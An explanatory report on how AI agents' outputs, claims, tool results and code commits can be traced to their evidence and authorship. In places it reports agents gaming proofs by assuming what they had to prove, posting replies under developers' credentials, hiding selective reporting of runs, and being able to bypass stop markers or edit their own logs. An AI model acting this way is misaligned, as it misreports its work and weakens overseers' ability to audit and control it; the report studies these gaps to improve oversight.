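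Disagreement between the report and the form is more informative, because at least one must be wrong. Suppose the agent's report to Dana correctly gives the number of files as nine, but the form has 12. Software that reads only the form would pass on the wrong number. The harness should keep both versions and flag the conflict. The log can show how many files the agent opened, but if the conflict is about the number of defects, somebody has to read `review.md`. Asking the model to make the two versions match would remove the warning without establishing which was right.

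Such conflicts could be common if the model writes the two versions separately. When Lee and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, the open-weight models gave wrong structured answers to about a quarter of the questions they got right in free text. A model should contradict itself less often if it has its report in context while it fills in the form.

### Structured results from tools

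Tools can return fixed fields too, and these are observed, not self-reported. The current rules for tools that connect through MCP are in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's revision of 28 July. A tool's definition may include an `outputSchema`. For Dana's `read_files` tool, it could look like this:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"opened": {"type": "integer"},
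                "failed": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required": ["opened", "failed"]}
```

After a call, the tool's server would return:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "{\"opened\": 4, \"failed\": 0}"}],
 "structuredContent": {"opened": 4, "failed": 0},
 "isError": false}
```

If a tool has an output schema, its server must return structured content that matches the schema. The client, meaning the agent's side of the connection, should check the match. The server should also include the same data as text so that older clients can use it. When a tool fails, the server sets `isError` to true and returns a text description of the problem, which the client should pass to the model so that the model can try again.

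According to the specification, `structuredContent` is unrelated to the "structured outputs" that models generate. The output schema guarantees that `opened` is a whole number, but not that the count is correct.

The specification has no rule for cases where the text and the structured content disagree. The two don't have to contain the same information. In one of its examples, the text gives the names and email addresses of two users, while the structured content also includes their identifiers.

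The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) allows structured content to be any JSON value, such as a plain list or a single number. Previously, it had to be a JSON object with named fields. Log software that expects named fields may need changes to handle other JSON values.

In practice, many tools return only text. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 open-source servers, most of them from a popularity ranking of June 2026, found the following:

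| What the server returned | Servers |
|---|---|
| Text containing JSON | 8 |
| Text written for reading, such as prose or Markdown | 10 |
| Structured content and text | 3 |
| Text only, after dropping a schema that the tool's code declared | 1 |

A program can recover fields from JSON inside text, but it has no schema to check them against. Converting results to prose can permanently lose data. For example, the server for Tavily, a web search service, receives detailed results with scores but passes on only titles, URLs and text. Some tools lose nothing by returning prose, such as a server that supplies documentation, because text is their intended output.

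Even a tool that declares an output schema may not follow it. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a user's post on Apple's developer site, reports that a tool in Apple's programming software declares a schema but returns no structured content, which breaks the protocol's rule.

When a server returns both structured and text versions, the harness should log both and note which one it gave to the model. A program can count Dana's files from the structured version. But if the model saw only the text, an auditor also needs the text to see what information the agent had.

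## How statements in an output are tied to their evidence

From the text that the tools returned, an auditor can see what information Dana's agent had when it wrote `review.md`, but not which part of it supports which sentence. If `review.md` contains the sentence "fees.py rounds an amount twice", Dana's colleague can find the tool call that opened `fees.py`, but he still has to search the file for the line the agent meant, and then do the same for every other sentence.

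Claim-level provenance saves him that search. The agent splits its output into claims, often one per sentence, and gives each claim a pointer to a tool result, a span of a file or a calculation. Two claims from the invented review could look like this:

```json
[{"claim": "fees.py rounds an amount twice.",
  "evidence": {"call": "call-2", "path": "fees.py", "line": 41,
               "text": "fee = round(round(amount * rate, 3), 2)"},
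  "relation": "compression"},
 {"claim": "Merchants lose a cent on some payments.",
  "evidence": {"call": "call-2", "path": "fees.py", "line": 41,
               "text": "fee = round(round(amount * rate, 3), 2)"},
  "relation": "inference"}]
```

Both claims cite the same line of code. The first only describes that line, but the second also depends on arithmetic. If a fee comes to 2.3446, the code rounds it to 2.345 and then to 2.35. Rounding once would give 2.34, so the merchant pays a cent too much.

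Some claims can't be verified from a single log line. To check "I reviewed all files", a reader needs the list of twelve files and every file-reading call. A pointer to only one of those calls would be genuine but very weak evidence for the claim.

### Records that a model writes with its answer

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a record of this kind for every sentence of its answer. The model answers questions about images and can call seven tools, including a text reader, a web search and a calculator. Each record names the tool turn (which call the evidence came from), the evidence span (the relevant part of the result) and one of three relations:

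| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The sentence repeats the evidence | The text reader returns "Yamaha", and the sentence gives that as the visible text |
| Compression | The sentence shortens the evidence without adding to it | A long description of a picture becomes "a Yamaha-branded motorcycle" |
| Inference | The sentence combines, compares or calculates from the evidence | The picture shows the manufacturer, a search gives its first racing date, and the sentence answers when it entered racing |

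A verifier first checks the format: every sentence needs a number and at least one record. It then asks three questions about each record. Did the agent make the cited call? Does the cited text come from that call's result? Does the stated relation hold between the text and the sentence? A record is valid only if all three answers are yes. During training, one invalid record cost the model its whole reward:

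```
reward = correct × all_valid × (1 + 0.5 × calls cited / calls made)
```

`correct` and `all_valid` are each 0 or 1. A correct answer that cites two of its three calls scores about 1.33, but adding one made-up quotation reduces the score to 0.

The results below are for one 8-billion-parameter model on 2,550 test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Answers whose records all passed |
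|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | 4,949 | Not applicable |
| Tool use and provenance records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the reward above | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

The 2.6-point gain between the first two rows is a fairer measure of the records' own effect than the 23.8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro that Yu and colleagues emphasise. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and had no training on the task. The model in the first row also never had the reinforcement learning that produced the model in the third.

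The records help a reviewer even where accuracy barely changes. In one run, the agent called the text reader, but no sentence in its answer cited the result. In a plain log, that call would have looked like part of the reasoning.

The model writes the pointers itself, which is a weakness. Software can partly make up for this, because looking up a call and searching its result for the quoted text requires no judgement. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for all the checks on the test answers, although a program could have done the first two more reliably.

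The program would need an unambiguous way to identify calls, and the prompts that Yu and colleagues print don't provide one. In the instructions for writing records, `GoogleSearch_3` means the third call of the run, which was a search. In the instructions for judging them, it means the third search. If a run's only search was its third call, the pointer would be valid under the first rule and broken under the second. A harness can avoid this ambiguity by using the call identifiers it already logs.

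Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a valid record doesn't prove that the model relied on the evidence. The model might have already had the answer and found a supporting passage afterwards. The training records were first drafted in a similar way. A model received the correct answer along with the tool results, then wrote sentences and pointers to fit. To remove citations that made no difference, the researchers deleted each cited item in turn and discarded records where neither the answer nor its provenance changed. This test is useful, but it can also discard a good citation when a second source supports the same answer.

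### The right number for the wrong thing

A number can appear in the cited source and still be the wrong number for the sentence. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 540 questions about filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

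NumTrace keeps five fields for each number in an agent's report. Two of them are "bindings", which record the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the number refers to. Scope shows, for example, whether the number covers one firm or its group.

One two-part question asked for ExxonMobil's total debt at the end of fiscal 2024 and the portion due within a year. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved passages from the annual report and quoted two lines, 4,955 for debt due within a year and 36,755 for long-term debt, both in millions of dollars. It chose a scale and the formula `a + b`, and the harness calculated the sum. The resulting report gave total debt as "$41.71 billion", with a pointer to the calculation. GPT-6 Astra reached the same total but gave $4.89 billion for the debt due within a year.

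| Field | Claude's $41.71 billion | GPT-6 Astra's $4.89 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The lines with 4,955 and 36,755, located by document and character position | The line with 4,892 |
| Stated binding | ExxonMobil, total debt, fiscal 2024, US dollars, whole company | The same, except that the concept is debt due within one year |
| Reference binding | Debt due within one year, plus total long-term debt | Long-term debt due within one year |
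| Derivation | Computed: 4,955 + 36,755 = 41,710 | Copied |
| First stage with a visible error | None | Extraction, when the model chose the line |

A program then runs three checks. The value check compares digits and repeats any arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's figure passes because 4,892 million rounds to 4.89 billion. It fails the binding check because it leaves out 63 million in bank loans, which bring all debt due within a year to 4,955 million. The support check requires an authoritative source that backs both the number and its meaning, so the figure fails that too.

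GPT-6 Astra's sentence accurately labelled the number "long-term debt due within one year". It still failed because NumTrace can take the concept from the question a number is meant to answer. The number is better described as a wrong answer than as a mislabelled number, and the benchmark counts both as errors.

Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes the value check but fails the binding check a "right number, wrong account" error. Counting these errors requires both verdicts for each claim, because two reports with the same pass rates can contain different numbers of them. For example, if ten of a report's 100 numbers fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, each check has a 90% pass rate and the report contains ten of these errors. If the same ten numbers fail both checks, the pass rates are still 90%, but the report contains none.

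| Agent | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Right number, wrong account | Share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 68% |

Agents rarely miscopied numbers. The hardest questions were about group holdings like Point72's. On those questions, only 42% to 49% of claims passed on binding, although the questions cover nine groups.

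In 37 of the "right number, wrong account" errors, the number matched the correct answer. One agent was asked about a limit in Apple's fiscal 2022 proxy statement and copied 50% from the fiscal 2024 one. Both documents give the same limit, so a check of the answer alone would have accepted it, but a reader who followed the pointer would have found the wrong year's document.

The scoring is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. While debugging, Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of scoring error, which raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its reports. A financial analyst then checked the final scorer on 360 claims. The resulting estimates are that about 20% of the claims the scorer failed on binding were correct and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. The scorer also depends on reference answers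 built from 216 rules, 194 of which were the researchers' own design choices, so a company could not simply run it on a new report.

### Tracing numbers in papers by research agents

Without reference answers, an auditor can still compare a report with the agent's own result files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, did this for a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems and wrote a paper on each. Their checker works as follows:

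1. It extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper, with the words around each one. For a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It indexes every number in the result files with its context, such as a field name or log line. It leaves out the agent's code, notes and paper, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
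3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value.
4. It scores how well the words around each entry match the words around the claim.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten nearby decoy values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for a reported 0.8749.

The score in step 4 is:

```
score = shared words / (√(all distinct words) × √(words around the claim))
```

If a claim has six words of context, an entry has four, and three of these words are shared, there are seven distinct words and the score is 3 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.46. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

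One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

To test the checker, two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers without seeing its verdicts. Of these, 45 were not results. Among the other 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 had a real value from the wrong source, and 6 had no source in the files. Real values from the wrong source therefore made up 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample. The researchers deliberately oversampled numbers that the checker had certified, so these figures don't show what share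 of all reported numbers were wrong.

One paper reported an error of 0.045 for a proposed method, but that number was the standard deviation from a different test. In another, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a timing of 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source weren't necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others without saving them.

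A search for invented numbers asks whether each value appears anywhere in the files. It misses these errors because the values do appear. Result files also contain so many numbers that coincidences are common: 88% of a separate set of decoys, which were wrong by design, matched something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared three methods:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
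|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the three best matches | 95% | 19 of 53 |
| The checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |

A certified number is therefore probably traceable. Lack of certification doesn't mean a number is probably false, since 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable on papers held back for the final test. The checker and the model work best together. Among claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

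All of this comes from one benchmark. The remedy Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest would probably help elsewhere too, though they didn't test it. An agent would name an entry in a result file, and software would insert the value, so the agent wouldn't have to retype it. The software could also write the pointer, making it an observed field. The agent could still choose the wrong entry, but a reader could see which one it had chosen.

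### Claims passed from one agent to another

Pointers to evidence can disappear when one agent summarises its findings for the next. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims from a fact-checking dataset through five agents in a row. The claims had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything.

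In one condition, the agents passed on only text. In the other, they passed on a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. An output preserved its provenance if it met five conditions:

1. It was valid JSON and contained a claim.
2. The support status matched the one the agent had received.
3. The source was the same.
4. The evidence was the same.
5. The history and the number of handovers matched the current stage.

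| After five agents | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout: claims with the same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same model throughout: unsupported share of the content | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models: claims with the same meaning | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five different models: unsupported share of the content | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The improvement is large, but Cao and Dou did not test the record's fields separately, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the record caused it. Putting the claim in its own field may have led the models to copy it instead of rewriting it. The models they tested had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

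Each agent was scored against what it had received, not against the original record. In the mixed chain, the fourth agent preserved complete provenance in only 64.6% of cases. The fifth scored 99.9%, but that doesn't mean the record had survived the whole chain. A harness could carry the source and history instead, so that no model had to copy them. Preserving provenance in either way doesn't make a claim true, and an unsupported claim can reach the last agent with its wording and its "unsupported" label intact.

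### Missing evidence and inference

Citations often fail to support the sentences they accompany. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by commercial AI search engines. The audit is old, but current models can still miss this problem when they check evidence, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it accepted the 19 unsupported numbers.

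A claim can cite real evidence and still mislead by leaving other evidence out. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, another study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. Every reported number could still have linked correctly to a real run. Likewise, the claim about merchants in Dana's review cites a real line, but it is false if `ledger.py` refunds the lost cent later.

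*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a stricter format for high-stakes decisions. Every claim must have evidence or be labeled an "assumption", which a person must approve. Conflicting claims must appear as explicit rebuttals, and a program rejects any argument that lacks a required step. Moghaddam reports no measurements, and the program can't detect a conflict if the model never adds the contrary evidence. But required steps can expose some omissions. If Dana's team required an entry for each of the twelve files, the agent would have to account for `webhooks.py`, and a program could compare that entry with the log.

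Inference is the hardest relation to check mechanically, and it accounts for 23% of the records in the TRACER dataset. A program can check some inferences by calculation. For example, it can add ExxonMobil's two debts, or run the code in `fees.py` with a fee of 2.3446 and confirm the extra cent. But if the agent advises Dana to fix that defect first, a pointer to line 41 only leads her to the code. She still has to judge whether a cent on some payments matters more than the effect of the other defect.

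## How files and code show which agent made them

Suppose Dana decides to have the rounding defect fixed first and asks `reviewer-1` to do it. The agent changes line 41 of `fees.py` so that it rounds only once. A year later, a new colleague wants to know where that line came from. He has the code, but nobody kept the log of the run. He can find out what wrote the line only if that information was stored with the code or in another record that he can match to it.

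### What Git records

Most software teams store code in Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit. A commit has an author, who wrote the change, a committer, who added it to the repository, and a message. Git might show the agent's fix like this:

```
commit 4be1...
Author:  Dana <dana@example>
Commit:  Dana <dana@example>
Date:    Mon Oct 5 11:20:04 2026

    Round the fee once

    Co-Authored-By: reviewer-1 <reviewer-1@example>
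```

Git normally takes the author's and committer's names from settings on the computer. If the agent works in Dana's terminal, Git records her as both without checking whether she wrote anything. The only sign of the agent here is the last line of the commit message, a trailer, which is a labelled line that a person or program can add to credit someone else.

Coding agents leave different marks. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains how researchers identified five agents in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests (proposed changes submitted to a project for review). GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Cursor's agent appears as a committer in 92.5% of its pull requests. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so the researchers could recognise its work only by the lines it adds to messages, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

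Users can change or remove these lines. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its trailer off. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A trailer may therefore be missing because of a setting, even when an agent wrote the code. Many projects also combine ("squash") a pull request's commits into one, which can mix an agent's code with a person's corrections.

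Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that the Git history could not settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no trailer naming an agent, which is consistent with both accounts.

### A proof that Git credits mostly to people

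Author fields can mislead on a large scale. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues used agents to formalise a central part of the proof of MIP\* = RE in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. MIP\* = RE is a result about which problems a referee can decide by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. People set the goals, resolved disagreements with the published proof and audited the final statement, but language-model sessions generated all 126,367 lines of the finished Lean library and all 2,778 commits.

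The Git metadata gives a very different picture:

| Account that Git lists as author | Agent named in a trailer | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | Not needed | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account | Yes | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account | No | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Git lists a person as the author of 2,314 commits (83.3%), and only 788 commits (28.4%) have any mark of an agent. Early in the project, agents ran in the developers' terminals and used the Git credentials on those machines. The team gave the agents separate accounts and set up trailers only later. Default settings were enough to cause the gap, without anyone trying to hide the agents' role.

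An outsider who counted marked commits would conclude that agents had done just over a quarter of the work. Lu and colleagues report a figure of 100%, but the repository's metadata can't confirm it. Their usage records show how much text most of the models processed, but about 2% of the 30.1 billion tokens have no model name, and 6.49 billion have no date. Because of the missing dates, an attempt to match an unmarked commit to a session by time could easily fail.

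Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the missing marks don't weaken this one. But they can make related mistakes harder to find. In this project, agents sometimes made a theorem easier by assuming part of what they had to prove, which Lean accepts. If one model had done this repeatedly, an author field with a developer's name would not have helped the team find its other commits.

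Agents also used developers' GitHub credentials to post 782 replies in the project's code reviews, so GitHub shows the replies as coming from people.

The team also used markers to control the agents. Automated repair jobs put a marker such as `[claude-review-fix]` in the first line of each commit message, and a program stopped the repairs after five marked commits in a row so that people could step in. An unmarked commit reset the count, so a repair agent that left out its marker could have continued past the limit.

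### Agent Trace

A trailer applies to a whole commit, even if an agent wrote only three of its lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification that the code-editor company published in January as version 0.1.0, links ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced them. Here is a record for Dana's fix, with some identifiers shortened and the conversation's address left out:

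```json
{"version": "0.1",
 "id": "3f2b8c1e-5d47-4a9b-8e60-7c1d2f9a4b35",
 "timestamp": "2026-10-05T11:20:09Z",
 "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "4be1..."},
 "tool": {"name": "review-harness", "version": "2.3"},
 "files": [
   {"path": "fees.py",
    "conversations": [
      {"url": "...",
       "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-x"},
       "ranges": [{"start_line": 41, "end_line": 41,
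                   "content_hash": "murmur3:7a20..."}]}]}]}
```

| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | Version of the specification, the record's identifier and the time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | Version-control system and the revision that the line numbers refer to | No |
| `tool` | Program that produced the record | No |
| `files` | Each file's path and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
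| `url` | Where to look up the conversation | No |
| `contributor` | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, with the model's name if available | No |
| `ranges` | First and last line, with an optional hash of the text between them | Yes |

To trace line 41, Dana's colleague runs `git blame`, which finds the commit that last changed the line and can give the line's number in that commit. He then finds the Agent Trace record for that commit and looks for a range containing that number. He needs the old number because somebody may have added lines above this one since then. If somebody has reformatted the line, `git blame` will return the reformatting commit, and he will have to search further back.

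The hash can help an auditor find code that has moved within a file or to another file, but it stops matching if anyone edits the text. Cursor's examples use MurmurHash3, which is designed for speed and not to resist forgery, so a match doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the code.

Git gives a commit a new identifier when a developer squashes it or rebases it (replays it on top of other changes), so a record can point to a commit that is no longer in the project's main history. Cursor leaves tool makers to solve this problem and choose where to store records. Its sample code includes a hook that captures a record whenever a file changes. If an agent writes code by running a script, the specification still attributes the code to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the run.

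A valid record can omit the model, commit and conversation, as the specification's minimal example does. That example marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as `ai`, but without a commit, a reader can't tell which version of the file those lines belong to. The specification's examples use the version number "0.1.0", which its schema rejects because it allows only two-part numbers such as "0.1".

Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the company behind Devin, explains that the format links to conversations instead of storing them because they can be too long to keep beside the code, and because a link helps keep personal information out of the record. Cognition says that a repository with these records will always be able to link back to the context that created it. That claim is too strong, because the link is optional and stops working once the company hosting the conversation deletes it.

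The specification lists four non-goals: tracking legal ownership, tracking the data that trained a model, assessing code quality, and requiring a particular interface. Dana's colleague could therefore learn from a record that a model wrote line 41, but not whether the line is correct.

Adoption is at an early stage. In January, Cognition named Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the supporters, but a product listed as a supporter may not write the records. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported "early signals of adoption", with support in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI. Thoughtworks advised teams to assess tools that use the format. Cursor still labels the specification a request for comments.

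### Guessing authorship from the work itself

If nobody recorded who wrote a commit, its style may offer clues. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories. They removed trailers and other signatures from the work of five agents, then trained programs to tell the agents' work from human work in repositories the programs had not seen.

The best detector had an ROC AUC of 0.859, meaning it ranked a random agent commit above a random human commit about 86% of the time. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. In 100,000 such commits, the detector would find roughly 2,900 of the 5,900 or so agent commits and also flag about 5,900 human commits, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

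The real error rate could be different, because "human" here means only that a commit had no recognised agent signature. Under that rule, all 1,990 unmarked commits in the Lean project would count as human. The detector may have been right about some of the commits it appeared to misclassify.

Most of the signal came from the commit message, not the code. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. Detection became much harder when the researchers compared commits of similar size or left an agent out of training. This table gives ROC AUC for a detector that used 32 measured features, where 0.5 is chance:

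| Test | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent included in training | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| Agent included, commits matched for size | 0.543 | 0.692 |
| Agent left out of training | 0.702 | 0.706 |

A ranking is also of limited use without a good cut-off. When the detector had not been trained on Claude Code, the cut-off chosen on other agents caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also changed over time, as a detector trained on data from June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. One possible reason for the dip is that fewer Copilot messages contained the usual "Initial plan" line during that period.

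Pull requests contain more text than single commits, which may make them easier to attribute. Ghaleb's program, AgenTag, removes agents' names, links and trailers from a pull request, then identifies which of five agents made it. It achieved a weighted F1 of 0.957 on 33,580 pull requests. This score combines precision and recall, and a perfect result is 1. OpenAI Codex made 65% of these pull requests and was among the easiest agents to recognise. When every agent counted equally, the score fell to 0.840. AgenTag's score for Claude Code was 0.446 when it used just the text, and 0.717 when Ghaleb left the names, links and trailers in.

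AgenTag also separated AI from human pull requests with an F1 of 0.89 and recognised agents it had not been trained on with an AUC of 0.84. The 0.89 comes from a balanced test, and the task would be harder in most repositories. If AgenTag misjudged 11% of AI pull requests and 11% of human ones, and agents made 5.9% of all pull requests (their share of commits in the other study), only about a third of the pull requests it flagged would come from agents.

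Another approach is to put a hidden mark in the text as the agent writes it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, designed this for text that several agents produced together and somebody later copied without its log. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has a secret key. At every token, the key and the preceding words determine which possible next tokens become slightly more likely.
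2. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each token of the finished text against each one.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a sliding window of tokens. The key with the highest average indicates the agent, and a change in the leading key suggests where another agent took over.

The average for agent a in the window that starts at token t is:

```
f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + ... + x_(t+w-1)(a)) / w
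```

Here x is one token's score under the agent's key and w is the number of tokens in the window. Nian and colleagues report accurate attribution after they removed agents' names and disturbed the boundaries between their contributions. But the method requires cooperating agents, a trusted auditor with every key, and control over how the model chooses tokens, which a team using a commercial model may not have. Like a commit trailer, it can't identify an agent that ran without it, although the mark can survive copying and pasting.

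A field that the harness writes during the run is usually much better evidence than a guess from style, because it can identify the exact model and session, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the agent's messages. The field still has to record which agent did the work. Git wrote the author fields in the Lean project at each commit, but they recorded whose credentials the agent used. A trailer naming an agent is good evidence that the agent took part, although anyone can type one, and a person's name with no trailer is only weak evidence that no agent was involved.

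Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record attribution in a form that survives edits and squashing, such as signed commit metadata. They also suggest that projects require disclosure and check for it automatically. This check can reject a commit without a disclosure but can't detect a false disclosure. A detector could help a maintainer decide which commits to ask about, but fewer than a third of the 1% of commits that the 32-feature detector ranked highest were known to come from agents.

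### Files outside Git

Agents also make figures, tables and datasets that may never enter a Git repository. A digest can connect such a file to a record even after somebody copies or renames it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that uses digests this way. It runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a lab notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application monitors the agent's tool calls and writes a separate log. For each call, the log records the tool, inputs, time, run and model, along with the files the agent read or wrote and a digest of each.

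The application labels every link between a call and a file according to how it established the link:

| What the application knows | Label |
|---|---|
| A reading or editing tool named the file | Observed |
| The file changed between checks before and after a command | Observed |
| The file changed, but a neighbouring call could have caused it | Inferred |
| Only the model says that it used the file | Declared |

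A declared link keeps that label permanently. "Inferred" has a narrower meaning here than in the provenance survey by Wang and colleagues.

The application also reports whether each file is current, stale or unverified. Suppose Dana's agent had used this system and cited `fees.py` in its notebook as evidence of the rounding defect. After the fix, the file's digest would no longer match, and the application would flag the citation as older than the latest version of the file. Without that warning, a reader could open the corrected line and conclude that the agent had invented the defect. For files over 512 MB, the application keeps only the size and modification time and marks the file as having no digest. It doesn't accept a match on those two values as proof that a file is unchanged.

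When the agent corrects a notebook entry, it adds a new one and the old entry stays visible with a line through it, so readers can see that the agent changed its conclusion. Because the notebook is still the agent's own account, Brueckner and colleagues gave the agent no tool for writing to the log. The agent could still change the log, however, because it can run commands with the researcher's permissions and the log is a plain-text file in the same project folder.

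The log, like a trace, can also miss files that a script only reads, so a figure that the script produced may have no observed link to the data behind it. The application doesn't detect rewrites that preserve a file's size and modification time, and it doesn't yet log work that it sends to remote computers.

The most serious gap is that the log doesn't record the software environment, including library versions, the Python version and random seeds. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

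A complete record is of little use to a colleague who never receives it. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for K-Dense, gave the same 20 research tasks to K-Dense and to Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, running the same model in both. Every set of files from K-Dense included a description of the software environment, and none from Claude Science did. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Science keeps this information inside the application, which the researchers did not check. K-Dense's agent wrote the description files that earned K-Dense credit, so the comparison doesn't test the log.

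K-Dense users can export the notebook as an archive that includes every file it cites. If Dana sends a colleague only a figure, he can still compute its digest and ask her to find the matching log entry.

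## What current agent frameworks keep and lose

Whether Dana can find that entry depends largely on what her agent framework saves by default. An agent framework is software for building or running agents, and it usually includes the harness.

### What the default settings save

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer as a JSONL file, which is plain text with one JSON entry per line. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, a guide to a program that collects these files, explains that Claude Code only adds to a transcript. Each subagent gets its own transcript. Claude Code does rewrite some related files during a run, and their earlier versions are lost unless another program copies them first.

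By default, Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days. Willison (2025), a software developer with 379 MB of them on his computer, complained about this. Users can lengthen the period, and he suggested 99,999 days. In May 2026, Anthropic still gave 30 days as the default and explained that the transcripts let users resume their sessions. According to its guide to Claude Code's files, however, recent versions keep transcripts from the Claude Desktop app indefinitely unless a setting imposes a limit. If Dana's team discovers a problem in the second month, it may find only some of the transcripts.

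The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, sends a trace of each run to OpenAI by default. The trace includes the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls unless the developer excludes them. Alias Robotics, whose own framework reuses the SDK's tracing, notes that organisations with a zero-data-retention policy at OpenAI can't use tracing. They have to record their runs another way.

Developers can also send an SDK run's trace to another service, whose defaults may differ. Before version 3.0, the monitoring service Sentry treated the inputs and outputs as personal data and left them out. The *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* package includes prompts and responses by default, contrary to the advice in the OpenTelemetry conventions. Two teams running the same agent with default settings could therefore end up with very different records.

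In a forum post, *Sensitive data in logs*, a user describes turning off the SDK's traces and its logging of model and tool data, then still finding the data in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard. This is a privacy problem for the developer, but it also means that an auditor who finds no trace should check for logs elsewhere.

Coding agents don't share a log format either. Khan and K S (2026) warn in *Soei* that the formats of tools such as Copilot, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor are specific to each vendor and change without notice. File locations can vary too. Anthropic's *Session Management*, a 2025 guide to the Claude Code SDK, gave `~/.config/claude/projects` as the transcript folder, while Willison found his transcripts under `~/.claude/projects`. A script that checked only one of these folders could miss a whole run.

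In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source coding agents and had to extract the record from each in a different way. The table includes those five. For them and for Codex, it gives the date of the code the researchers examined.

| Framework | What it saves by default | Limits of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (May 2026) | JSONL transcripts, with a separate one for each subagent | Deleted after 30 days, with exceptions |
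| OpenAI Agents SDK (undated documentation) | Trace sent to OpenAI, with model and tool inputs and outputs | Unavailable under zero data retention |
| Codex (24 August 2026) | Session log | Not append-only |
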